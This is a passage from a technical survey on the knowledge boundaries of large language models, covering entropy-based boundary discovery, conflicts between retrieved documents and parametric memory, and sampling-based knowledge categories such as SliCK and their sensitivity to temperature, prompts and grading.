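*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* counts both kinds of unknown as known unknowns. It also equates prompt-agnostic knowledge with known knowns and prompt-sensitive knowledge with unknown knowns. The second choice replaces the model's awareness of what it knows with sensitivity to the prompt, which is a different property. A model could answer "Oasis" under every phrasing and still assign that answer only 50% confidence. Another could fail on phrasing A but correctly report that a hint might help.

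The formulas can't capture awareness because they contain only the probability of the correct answer. Suppose two models both give "The Rain" a probability of 0.1 when asked for Oasis's earlier name, however the question is worded. One gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.85, and the other gives 0.85 to "Inspiral Carpets". The first has a known unknown and the second an unknown unknown, but both are model-specific unknowns under the formulas. Distinguishing them would require a second condition, on how the model responds when it lacks the answer.

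### Generating questions on either side

Yin and colleagues' search starts from a list of known facts. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, instead have one model write the questions and another answer them. The question writer, GLM-4-9B, is somewhat larger than the three models they test, and they assume that it knows more. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. Here each choice is a question, and the reward depends on the entropy of the reply, a measure of how widely the answering model spreads its probability over possible tokens:

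$$E = -\sum_{w \in V} P(w) \log P(w), \qquad r_t = |E_{t-1} - E_t|$$

$V$ is the vocabulary, and the reward $r_t$ is the size of the change in entropy from one reply to the next. The program usually asks the question with the highest expected reward, but sometimes picks one at random to explore new areas.

Across more than 2,000 replies, the entropies formed two clusters, with only about 20% of questions in between. Wang and Lu place questions with an entropy of 40 or less within the model's knowledge and those with 170 or more beyond it. Three of their examples on each side are:

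| Within | Entropy | Beyond | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portico of the Aetolians and Delphi refer to what culture? | 26.30 | What challenges might future telemedicine face? | 205.71 |
| What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War? | 26.63 | Are there limits to human creativity? | 211.29 |
| Which Enlightenment thinker was against the separation of powers? | 27.84 | What sort of life exists in the center of the cosmos? | 197.64 |

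Entropy alone determines which side of the knowledge boundary a question falls on, regardless of whether the model's answers are correct. If a model confidently answered "The Stone Roses" to the Boardwalk question, that question would count as within its knowledge. The treaty question doesn't have a single correct answer, because Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties.

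The problem on the other side is different: long replies tend to have high total entropy whether or not the model knows the subject. A model can write a good answer about telemedicine, but there are many good answers, and they tend to be long. Even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy at a single step can't exceed about 17 bits, so a value of 205 must be a total over many tokens.

Entropy carries some information about whether a question has an answer. On Amayuelas and colleagues' dataset of known and unknown questions, Wang and Lu averaged its results for answerable and unanswerable questions and got 69.8%, compared with 61.5% for the best of seven other methods. But the questions in the right-hand column would be open for any model or person, so they are a poor guide to where a particular model's knowledge ends. Finding that boundary would take questions like the one about the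 Boardwalk, where someone has the answer and can check the model's reply.

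## Knowledge in the weights and knowledge from outside

A model that can't answer the Boardwalk question from memory can usually answer it when given a web page about Oasis. The formal boundaries describe only the weights, so the fact stays outside the model's parametric boundary even if the model can answer correctly with a search tool.

### Two kinds of memory

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, popularized the terms for these two sources. Their system had a parametric memory, the weights of a 400-million-parameter model called BART, and a non-parametric memory, which was Wikipedia cut into 21 million short passages. For a question $x$, a retriever picks the few passages $z$ that seem most relevant. BART then computes the probability of an answer $y$ with each passage in turn, and the system averages these, giving more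 weight to the passages that the retriever rated higher:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the retriever's weights and $\theta$ for BART's. Suppose the retriever gives a probability of 0.7 to a passage about Oasis and 0.3 to one about another club. If BART gives "Oasis" a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.2 with the second, the total probability of "Oasis" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

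To show that the knowledge came from outside, Lewis and colleagues swapped one copy of Wikipedia for another without changing the weights. They asked about 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 copy, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders but only 4% of the 2018 ones. With the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 ones.

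A model can answer far more questions correctly when given a relevant document than from its weights alone. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked GPT-4o 238 questions about news stories from March 2024. It got 8.8% right on its own and 97.1% right when given the article.

Facts can also move from one memory to the other. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains an add-on memory to imitate the predictions a model makes when given retrieved text, without changing the model's own weights. The system then no longer needs the text. Such a fact is inside the parametric boundary only if the add-on counts as part of the model.

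### Making the sources disagree

Closed-book questions show what a model can answer without documents, but not which source it uses when it has both its weights and a document to draw on. If the model answers "Oasis" with and without the web page, the two sources agree, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) solved this by editing the document. In the paper's example, the edited passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany". For the Boardwalk question, we could replace "Oasis" with "The Stone Roses" throughout the page. The answer "Oasis" would then have to come from the weights, unless the model could infer it from the rest of the page.

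They tested T5 models, which they had trained to answer Natural Questions using a retrieved passage. If $p_o$ is the share of questions that get the original answer and $p_s$ the share that get the substitute, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

They also tried adding altered passages to the training data, which nearly eliminated the reliance on memory:

| Test questions | Ratio with ordinary training | Ratio after training on altered passages too |
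|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New, but with an answer that occurs in training | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New, with an answer that doesn't | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| From another dataset, about news | 9.3% | 0.6% |

On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

A low ratio may mean that the model never learned the original answer, rather than that it relies on documents over its memory. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, but it could have taken those answers from the passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes a similar objection, that the ratio is uninformative when the model may never have learned the original answer. The ratio also ignores all replies other than the two answers it compares. A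 model that answers "Oasis" 10% of the time, "The Stone Roses" 10% and something else 80% has a ratio of 50%.

Later studies often found the opposite tendency. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models rely little on memorized answers when retrieval is good. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave the document's answer a higher probability than the original answer in 88% of 400 substitution examples. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes such differences to the quality of the evidence, the number of passages and the task. A fluent passage written to support the wrong answer is more persuasive than an existing passage with a name swapped.

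### From ClashEval to current models

In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with correct documents and ones altered to be wrong by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names slightly or heavily, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source document lists as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It switched to 45 mg when an altered document listed that dose, but still answered 20 mg when the altered dose was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

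The first two columns below cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The last covers the reverse.

| Model | Followed the wrong document | Kept its own right answer | Followed the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
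| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |

Elsewhere the paper reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, exactly half the figure here. The other models' figures are also half as large, apparently because that calculation divides by the total number of cases of both kinds.

Models followed the document less when they had given their own answer a higher probability. *When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in repeated runs of ClashEval's questions about years. When a model almost always recalled the right year unaided, it soon rejected the document's year as the error in it grew. When a model rarely or never recalled the right year, it accepted the document's year over 70% of the time, even when that year was off by a century or two.

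Telling a model which source to use doesn't cleanly separate its own knowledge from what it reads either. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first found answers that each model gave consistently under several wordings of a question, then added a passage and told the model to rely only on its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage supported its answer, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible case for another answer, and 33.7% when that case was plausible. The questions had more than one defensible answer, so switching broke the instruction but wasn't necessarily a factual mistake. When the instruction was to rely only on the passage, an implausible passage lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 31 points.

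Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that every model got right at least 80% of the time. When they added a document arguing for a wrong option, the models mostly chose that option. The models did the same on one of two older benchmarks, but not on the other, FaithEval, whose false claims are easier to spot. Overall, only about a third of the replies pointed out the conflict. A wrong answer given with a document is therefore poor evidence that the weights lack the right one, so a closed-book test has to come first.

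Some researchers have identified attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that seem to favor either the model's memory or the document. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

### Deciding when to search

Searching takes time and can turn up a bad page, so developers would like a model to search only for what isn't in its weights. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), by Mallen and colleagues, introduced PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Without retrieval, models tended to answer more accurately about popular subjects, and retrieval helped the smaller models most. The paper therefore proposed retrieving only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold, set separately for each type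 of question.

Popularity is a rough guide, because facts about a famous subject can be obscure. Under the rule, a model might not search for Oasis's earlier name, which the invented model in the quadrants example got wrong.

An alternative is to search when the model gives its closed-book answer a low probability. Zhou and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Across five models, over 88% of the questions with a confidence score of at least 0.90 were ones the model got right in at least 85% of 32 runs. Skipping the search above that score would usually be safe on such questions, but would still miss some confident mistakes.

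The same signal can help decide whether to believe a document that the system has already fetched, though this saves no searches. Wu and colleagues compared three rules for GPT-4o, with shares of all cases:

| Rule | Correct | Wrongly followed the document | Wrongly kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the answer given with the document | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Use whichever answer has the higher probability | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
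| Use whichever answer ranks higher among answers of its kind | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

The third rule works better because the model nearly always assigns high probability to an answer it can copy from a document, so the raw probabilities favor the document. However, the rule also rejects more correct documents.

Zhou and colleagues combined confidence with a debate in which one agent defends the document and another, which can't see it, argues against it. Compared with a few-shot prompt, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 74.6% but lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 70.9% to 69.8%, so the added complexity isn't reliably worthwhile.

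### Checking the training data

All these tests infer what is in a model's weights from its behavior. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also checks what OLMo 2 was trained on, which is possible because its developers published the training data. The paper sorts facts by whether they appeared in that data and whether the model answers correctly. If a fact appeared, a correct answer is labeled "robust memorization" and a wrong one "knowledge attrition". For facts that did not appear, the corresponding labels are "systematic generalization" and "epistemic void", respectively.

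The seen questions came from passages in the training data, and the unseen ones concerned events after the model's cutoff. All were multiple choice with four options. For the main results, Ye and colleagues dropped every unseen question that any of three model sizes had answered correctly, even once in 11 tries, when asked without options. This removes questions answerable from older knowledge, but it also guarantees that the remaining ones are hard. Their appendix gives results without the filter:

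| Questions | 7B accuracy | 7B probe score | 32B accuracy | 32B probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, from the web | 70.1% | 83.3% | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| Later events, filtered | 32.9% | 64.3% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Later events, unfiltered | 47.5% | 80.8% | 60.5% | 83.0% |

Exposure clearly affects accuracy, but the filter accounts for a good part of the gap. The filter also affects how well the 32B model judges its own answers. Those judgments were right 80% to 84% of the time on seen questions, 53% to 55% on filtered unseen questions, and 64% to 67% on unfiltered unseen questions.

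Ye and colleagues also conclude that models store rare facts that they fail to express. For subjects that appear only once in the training data, the 7B model had a probe score of 84% but an accuracy of 54%. However, the probe score is the average probability that the probe gives to correct answers, not the share of facts stored. The unfiltered events from after the training cutoff scored about as high, and the model can't have stored those. The probe may be picking up how plausible an answer is, or related knowledge from before the cutoff. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular fact is in the weights.

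### Answers from more than one source

Some answers draw on both the weights and outside text. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, the retrieved passages mattered most at the start of each book title, and the weights could supply the rest. Given only the opening "The Sun", BART without retrieval continued with "The Sun Also Rises". This shows that the title was in the weights, but not that BART would have connected it with Hemingway unprompted. Similarly, a correct answer given after a hint, such as the answer's first letter or the opening of the article the fact came from, doesn't show that the model would have produced it without the hint.

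A question can also give away part of the fact it asks for. Phrasing C of the Boardwalk question does this by mentioning Manchester. One check is to leave out the club and ask only for a famous Manchester band. If the model is just as likely to answer "Oasis", the longer question hasn't tested whether it knows about the gig.

Inference is harder to rule out. The 32B model scored 60.5% on events after its cutoff, far above the 25% expected from guessing. It could probably infer some of those answers from older facts, for instance that a leader in office before the cutoff was still in office afterwards. Lewis and colleagues' system got 11.8% right on the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. It may have remembered those answers or worked them out from clues in the passages.

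The formal definitions don't distinguish remembered answers from inferred ones. Ye and colleagues' scheme separates them if the fact was absent from the training data. But they look for names by exact matching, so they could miss a passage that states the fact in other words.

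## Categories based on repeated sampling

A model's answer can depend on the prompt or on random sampling, so researchers often ask the same question many times and categorize it by how many answers are correct. These categories are less precise than they sound, because a question's category depends heavily on how many answers researchers collect, how they collect them and how many must be correct.

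Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known scheme, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They studied what happens when fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, includes facts that the model doesn't know, so they first had to label each example as known or unknown to the model.

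### How SliCK sorts a question

The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model not yet trained to follow instructions. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", made from entries in the Wikidata database. Since the model could only continue text, each prompt began with four example questions and answers of the same type. For example, a question about someone's job followed four questions and answers about other people's jobs.

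The procedure for each question has three steps:

1. Pick ten random sets of four examples, which gives ten prompts.
2. For each prompt, generate one answer by greedy decoding and 16 by sampling at a temperature of 0.5.
3. Compare all 10 × (1 + 16) = 170 answers with the gold answer, and accept only exact matches.

Gekhman and colleagues write $P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$ for the chance that the model $M$ gives the correct answer $a$ to the question $q$ at temperature $T$, with random examples in the prompt. The share of correct answers among the ten greedy ones estimates it for $T = 0$, and the share among the 160 sampled ones estimates it for $T > 0$. The two estimates determine the category:

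| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example (gold answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
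| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

For Toledo District, which is in Belize, some of the greedy answers were "Punta Gorda" and others were "Belmopan", the national capital. For McGrew, greedy decoding gave "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only in the sampled answers. For Benedict, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. (The paper's counts for its 81,700 training questions differ slightly from the shares above, with 25% MaybeKnown and 34% Unknown.)

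Greedy answers matter more than sampled ones in this scheme. One correct greedy answer out of ten makes a fact MaybeKnown, even if all 160 samples are wrong. If no greedy answer is correct, the fact is at most WeaklyKnown, however many samples are correct. In the invented example from the background section, greedy decoding always gave "The Stone Roses", although "Oasis", which is correct, was the more probable complete answer. If all ten prompts produced those same probabilities, "Oasis" would make up almost 40% of the samples at temperature 0.5, and the fact would still be only WeaklyKnown.

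### Testing the categories with fine-tuning

No list exists of what PaLM 2-S knows, so Gekhman and colleagues could not check the labels directly. They tested whether the labels predicted how the model would behave after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on sets of 6,142 examples and tested it on questions that shared no people, places or answers with the training examples. The model therefore had to answer the test questions from knowledge it had before fine-tuning.

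When half the training examples were Known (the first three categories together) and half were Unknown, the model learned the Known ones much faster. Its accuracy on held-back questions peaked early, typically after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned every example, and its test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

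Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the Unknown examples were harmful or merely useless by removing them and training on the rest. When they stopped training at the model's peak performance, removing the examples made almost no difference. But after 50 passes through the data, the model did clearly better without them, and the gap was larger when they had made up more of the data. So Unknown examples do little harm until the model learns them.

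A linear regression summarizes the pattern. If $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, then test accuracy in percent is roughly

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and stages. For the half-and-half set, it predicts that learning all the Unknown examples lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the observed drop. The effect also appeared on types of question absent from the training set, with smaller coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0. For example, learning the location of an obscure village could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

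The next experiment used training sets from a single category. Except in the last column, these are test accuracies at the peak:

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% | 43.2% |
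| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 25.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 98.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% | 1.8% | 41.8% |

MaybeKnown facts made better training examples than the best-known facts. They raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions by almost ten points and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown ones. The natural mix did about as well at its peak, so including some MaybeKnown examples seems to be enough. Training on Unknown examples alone for 50 passes cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.6% to 55.8%.

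The table is also the main evidence for the categories. Accuracy falls from each category to the next in every row, and the split between HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown mattered for training. On Unknown test questions, accuracy never rose above 3.2% with any training set at either stopping point. Gekhman and colleagues infer that at most about 3% of the Unknown labels are wrong. This is good evidence that the model can't produce these answers, but weaker evidence that the facts are missing from its weights, because a model that stored a fact but could never produce it would fail both the original test and the later one.

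These results all came from one model, but the central result holds for others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used 20 prompts with three examples each to label facts for three open models. In the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned Unknown facts. Without Unknown facts in the training set, it stayed around 96%. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell more, from about 64% to 43%.

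The harm from learning Unknown facts also seems to depend on how closely the new names resemble ones the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues taught the small model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Accuracy on real facts fell by as much as 39 points when the places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", but by at most 4 when the names were random codes. All these facts were equally new, and the model learned both kinds perfectly.

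### P(True), a rival criterion

Another way to find unknown facts is to show the model a question with its gold answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model responds "True", and a fact would count as unknown if this probability is below some threshold. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 to have models assess their own answers, but it can be computed for any proposed answer.

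Gekhman and colleagues tried every P(True) threshold from 0 to 1 and compared the results with SliCK. When both methods labeled the same share of test questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of P(True)'s unknowns than of SliCK's. The model had therefore rated as false many answers that it could later produce. They describe this comparison as preliminary. It also favors SliCK, because the result depends on how well each method predicts what the model will generate, and SliCK measures generation directly.

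Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out* used a different test, which measured how well various scores rank right answers above wrong ones. P(True) did better than the probability of generating an answer for all three models and all four types of question. These models had also been trained to follow instructions, which may have helped them with true-or-false prompts.

The Volvo B58 question shows a weakness of scoring only the gold answer. Gemma gave the gold answer, "Volvo Buses", a P(True) of 0.98, so the fact would count as known under almost any threshold. But it also gave "BMW Group" 0.98 and "BMW" 0.94. If a model gives high scores to nearly every plausible answer, nearly every fact would be classified as known, so the method needs to compare the gold answer's score with the scores of wrong answers.

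### Missed facts and lucky guesses

A finite number of draws can miss an answer that the model sometimes gives. If the model gives the correct answer with probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance that all $n$ draws miss it is $(1-p)^n$. If the model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, the chance that 160 draws all miss it is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20%. If the greedy answers miss it too, SliCK labels the fact Unknown.

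The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when every draw is wrong. The usual convention is to find the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time, which is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large:

| Draws, all wrong | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

With eight draws, a model could give the right answer almost a third of the time and still appear not to know it. Sampling 1,000 times is likely to miss the right answer only if the model gives it so rarely that the miss seldom matters in practice. In *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. Drawing more would probably have changed little, since for one model's answers to questions about authors, the last 200 draws added new answers with a combined probability of only 0.003.

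SliCK's 160 draws are less informative than 160 independent ones because they share ten prompts. Suppose that one random set of examples in ten raises the chance of a correct answer to 10%, and the others leave it at zero. The average is still 1%, but SliCK's samples would now include no correct answer about 43% of the time, because the ten prompts may not include a helpful set. Using more prompts with fewer draws from each would be better. Gekhman and colleagues found that using fewer than ten prompts made the Unknown label less reliable.

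The opposite mistake is to count a lucky guess as knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. This is plausible for a question about someone's spouse, which has billions of possible answers, but less convincing for McGrew's job. If a model guessed "journalist" 5% of the time for anyone it had never heard of, 160 draws would include that guess at least once 99.97% of the time, and the job of nearly every obscure journalist would be classified as at least WeaklyKnown.

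The share of Unknown questions varies by question type in a way that is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. Only 5% of questions about which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where someone was born. Models may well know more about countries, but a guess is also more likely to be right because there are far fewer countries than towns.

Guessing can even produce the top label, HighlyKnown. A model that places every village with a French-sounding name in France will give the same answer under all ten prompts, and it will usually be right. Kaplan and colleagues kept only question types for which at least 30% of the facts were HighlyKnown. The four that remained ask about countries, capitals and languages, and *Inside-Out* classes all four as easy to guess. Their small Qwen model had 46.6% HighlyKnown facts on these questions, about twice PaLM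 2-S's share on its broader set, but this difference reflects the questions more than the models.

### Temperature, prompt examples and string matching

Taken literally, SliCK's condition for Unknown is almost impossible to meet. It requires the correct answer to have zero probability at every temperature, but temperature sampling gives every token at least a tiny probability. Gekhman and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which rules out some answers. Without such a limit, a fact is Unknown only for a given number of samples at a given temperature.

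The temperature can matter more than the number of draws. At temperature 1, Gemma gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and the correct answer "Volvo" 0.012. If we treat each answer as a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so "Volvo" drops to about 0.02%. The chance of seeing it at least once in 160 draws then falls from about 86% to about 4%, so the same fact would probably be classified as known at temperature 1 and unknown at 0.5. The temperature matters much less when no single wrong answer dominates.

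The examples in the prompt also affect the answers, even when they are all of the same type as the question. They can show the model how specific to be, such as whether to name a county or a state. But SliCK always words the question the same way, so it could label a fact as Unknown even though the formal definitions place it inside the knowledge boundary.

Grading adds another source of error. The question about Benedict is hard partly because several US states have a place with that name. The gold answer refers to the one in Minnesota, but the answer "Minnesota" would fail the exact-match test. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed this test and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the gold answer, and 4 were more or less specific than it. They considered this accurate enough. However, if the only correct answer among 170 is marked wrong, a Known fact will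 look Unknown, so small grading errors can matter more here than in an ordinary accuracy score.

Accepting more variants of an answer can considerably increase the number of facts counted as known. In a pilot for *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, the gold answers came from Arabic sources, and only 6 of 200 facts counted as known when the model answered in English. Adding alternative names raised the count to 30.

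Looser matching doesn't solve the problem of specificity. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) accept any response that contains the gold answer or a recorded variant. One of their examples of a model getting worse is a question about where the cinematographer Amir Mokri was born. The model answered "Iran" before fine-tuning and "Tehran" afterwards. Tehran is in Iran, so the model may not have lost any knowledge, even though its answer no longer matched the expected one.

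### How the rules change the labels

Later researchers have kept SliCK's category names, or similar ones, but changed the rules:

| Scheme | Answers per question | Highest category | In between | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SliCK | 10 greedy and 160 sampled | All 10 greedy answers correct | Any other correct answer | None of 170 correct |
| Pletenev and colleagues | 10 greedy | All 10 correct | 1 to 9 correct | None correct |
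| Zhou and colleagues | 32 sampled | At least 28 correct | 1 to 27 correct | None correct |
| *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* | 8 sampled | At least 6 correct | 2 to 5 correct | 0 or 1 correct |

Zhou and colleagues divide the middle group in two, with "Maybe Known" starting at 10 correct answers. They also draw all 32 samples from one prompt, whereas SliCK counts a fact as "Highly Known" only if the model still answers correctly when the examples in the prompt change.

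Suppose a model gives "Oasis" in 20% of samples and never as its greedy answer. Ignoring differences in temperature and prompts, SliCK would almost certainly label the fact WeaklyKnown, and Zhou and colleagues' scheme usually would too. Pletenev and colleagues' scheme would label it Unknown because it has no WeaklyKnown category. The eight-sample rule would be about equally likely to label it weak or unknown.

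A fact that a model gets right once in eight tries is unknown under that last rule, but SliCK counts a fact as known after a single correct answer. Such facts make up 2% to 9% of the unknown facts in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, depending on the model. Which rule is right depends on whether one correct answer in eight is probably luck or shows a trace of knowledge, and this can't be determined from the data alone.

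With so few samples, chance also moves facts across the line. If the true rate is 25%, exactly the cut-off for weak knowledge, the probability of getting fewer than two correct answers out of eight is

$$0.75^8 + 8 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^7 \approx 0.37$$

So about 37% of such facts would be labelled unknown. A fact with a true rate of 75% would fall below the cut-off for known about 32% of the time. The middle category is the least stable because a fact can leave it in either direction. Only 59.6% of the weak labels stayed the same when the researchers drew new samples from one model.

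### Following facts from one category to another

Pletenev and colleagues used their three categories to track what a model learns and forgets. They worked with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 21,036 facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. At the start, 68% of the facts were Unknown, 19% MaybeKnown and 13% HighlyKnown. The examples in their prompts didn't match the type of question because they came from a general quiz dataset, which may have made the test harder than SliCK's.

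They then taught the model between 1 and 3,000 of the Unknown facts with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With 3,000 facts and no other training data, the model learned 98% of them. Across all 21,036 facts, 22.2% moved to a higher category and 23.5% to a lower one. The 3,000 taught facts are 14% of the total, so they probably account for much of the upward movement. The downward movement resembles the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found with full fine-tuning.

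Accuracy also fell on other tests, from 67.7% to 57.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 38.2% to 29.4% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA reduced forgetting only slightly compared with full fine-tuning. Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts ended at 83.4% with LoRA and 78.0% with full fine-tuning.

A question can also change category without a change in the model's knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model declined to answer 15% of the questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". After fine-tuning on even ten facts, it almost never declined. For example, it first declined to name the home arena of the Anaheim Storm, then gave an answer that counted as correct after fine-tuning. The training examples had nothing to do with that team, so the model may have already known the answer, or it may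 have started guessing. The three categories can't distinguish these cases because a refusal and a wrong answer both count as failures.

### From short answers to single claims

SliCK needs a short answer that a program can compare with the reference answer, but people often ask for explanations or biographies that contain dozens of claims. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) tests each claim separately. A second model writes five differently worded questions about the claim, and the model under test answers each one twice at temperature 0.5. The second model then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

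A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce a supporting answer and at most two produce a contradicting one. Requiring support from two questions reduces the risk that a claim counts as known only because one question gives the answer away. Using different wordings also accounts for variation that SliCK leaves out. The rule is still lenient, because two supporting answers out of ten can be enough, even alongside two contradicting ones. By this criterion, 79.4% of the claims that required factual knowledge in a set of training responses counted as known for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.

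Becker and colleagues removed the unknown claims from the responses and fine-tuned the model on the rest. When the model wrote biographies, a fact-checking system found support for 56.2% of its claims, up from 36.0% with the original responses. The labels seem to track what the model can say reliably. But the model also declined about half of the 500 requests, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

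## Consistent wrong answers and unknown unknowns

SliCK labels a fact Unknown when all 170 answers are wrong, whether or not they agree. For the village of Benedict, the model named four different states, which looks like guessing. Oasis's earlier name would get the same label if a model answered "Inspiral Carpets" every time. A user who repeated the question would notice a problem only in the first case. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects to accuracy scores in general because they don't separate confident mistakes from suitably uncertain ones.

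*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 repeat in meaning, even if the wording differs. This definition is strict, since a model that gives the same wrong answer in 95% of samples would meet it less than half the time.

### Splitting the unknown facts by confidence

Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, keep SliCK's three categories for known facts and divide the Unknown category into three more. They ask each question seven times, once with greedy decoding and six times with sampling. If every answer is wrong, they measure confidence by the share of the most common one:

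$$P_{\text{Confidence}} = \max_i \frac{f_i}{n}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of times that answer $i$ appears among the $n$ answers. The table applies the six categories to the Boardwalk question, with invented answers:

| Category | Greedy answer | Sampled answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly Known | Oasis | Oasis every time | 6 |
| Maybe Known | Oasis | Some or all wrong | 5 |
| Weakly Known | The Stone Roses | Oasis at least once | 4 |
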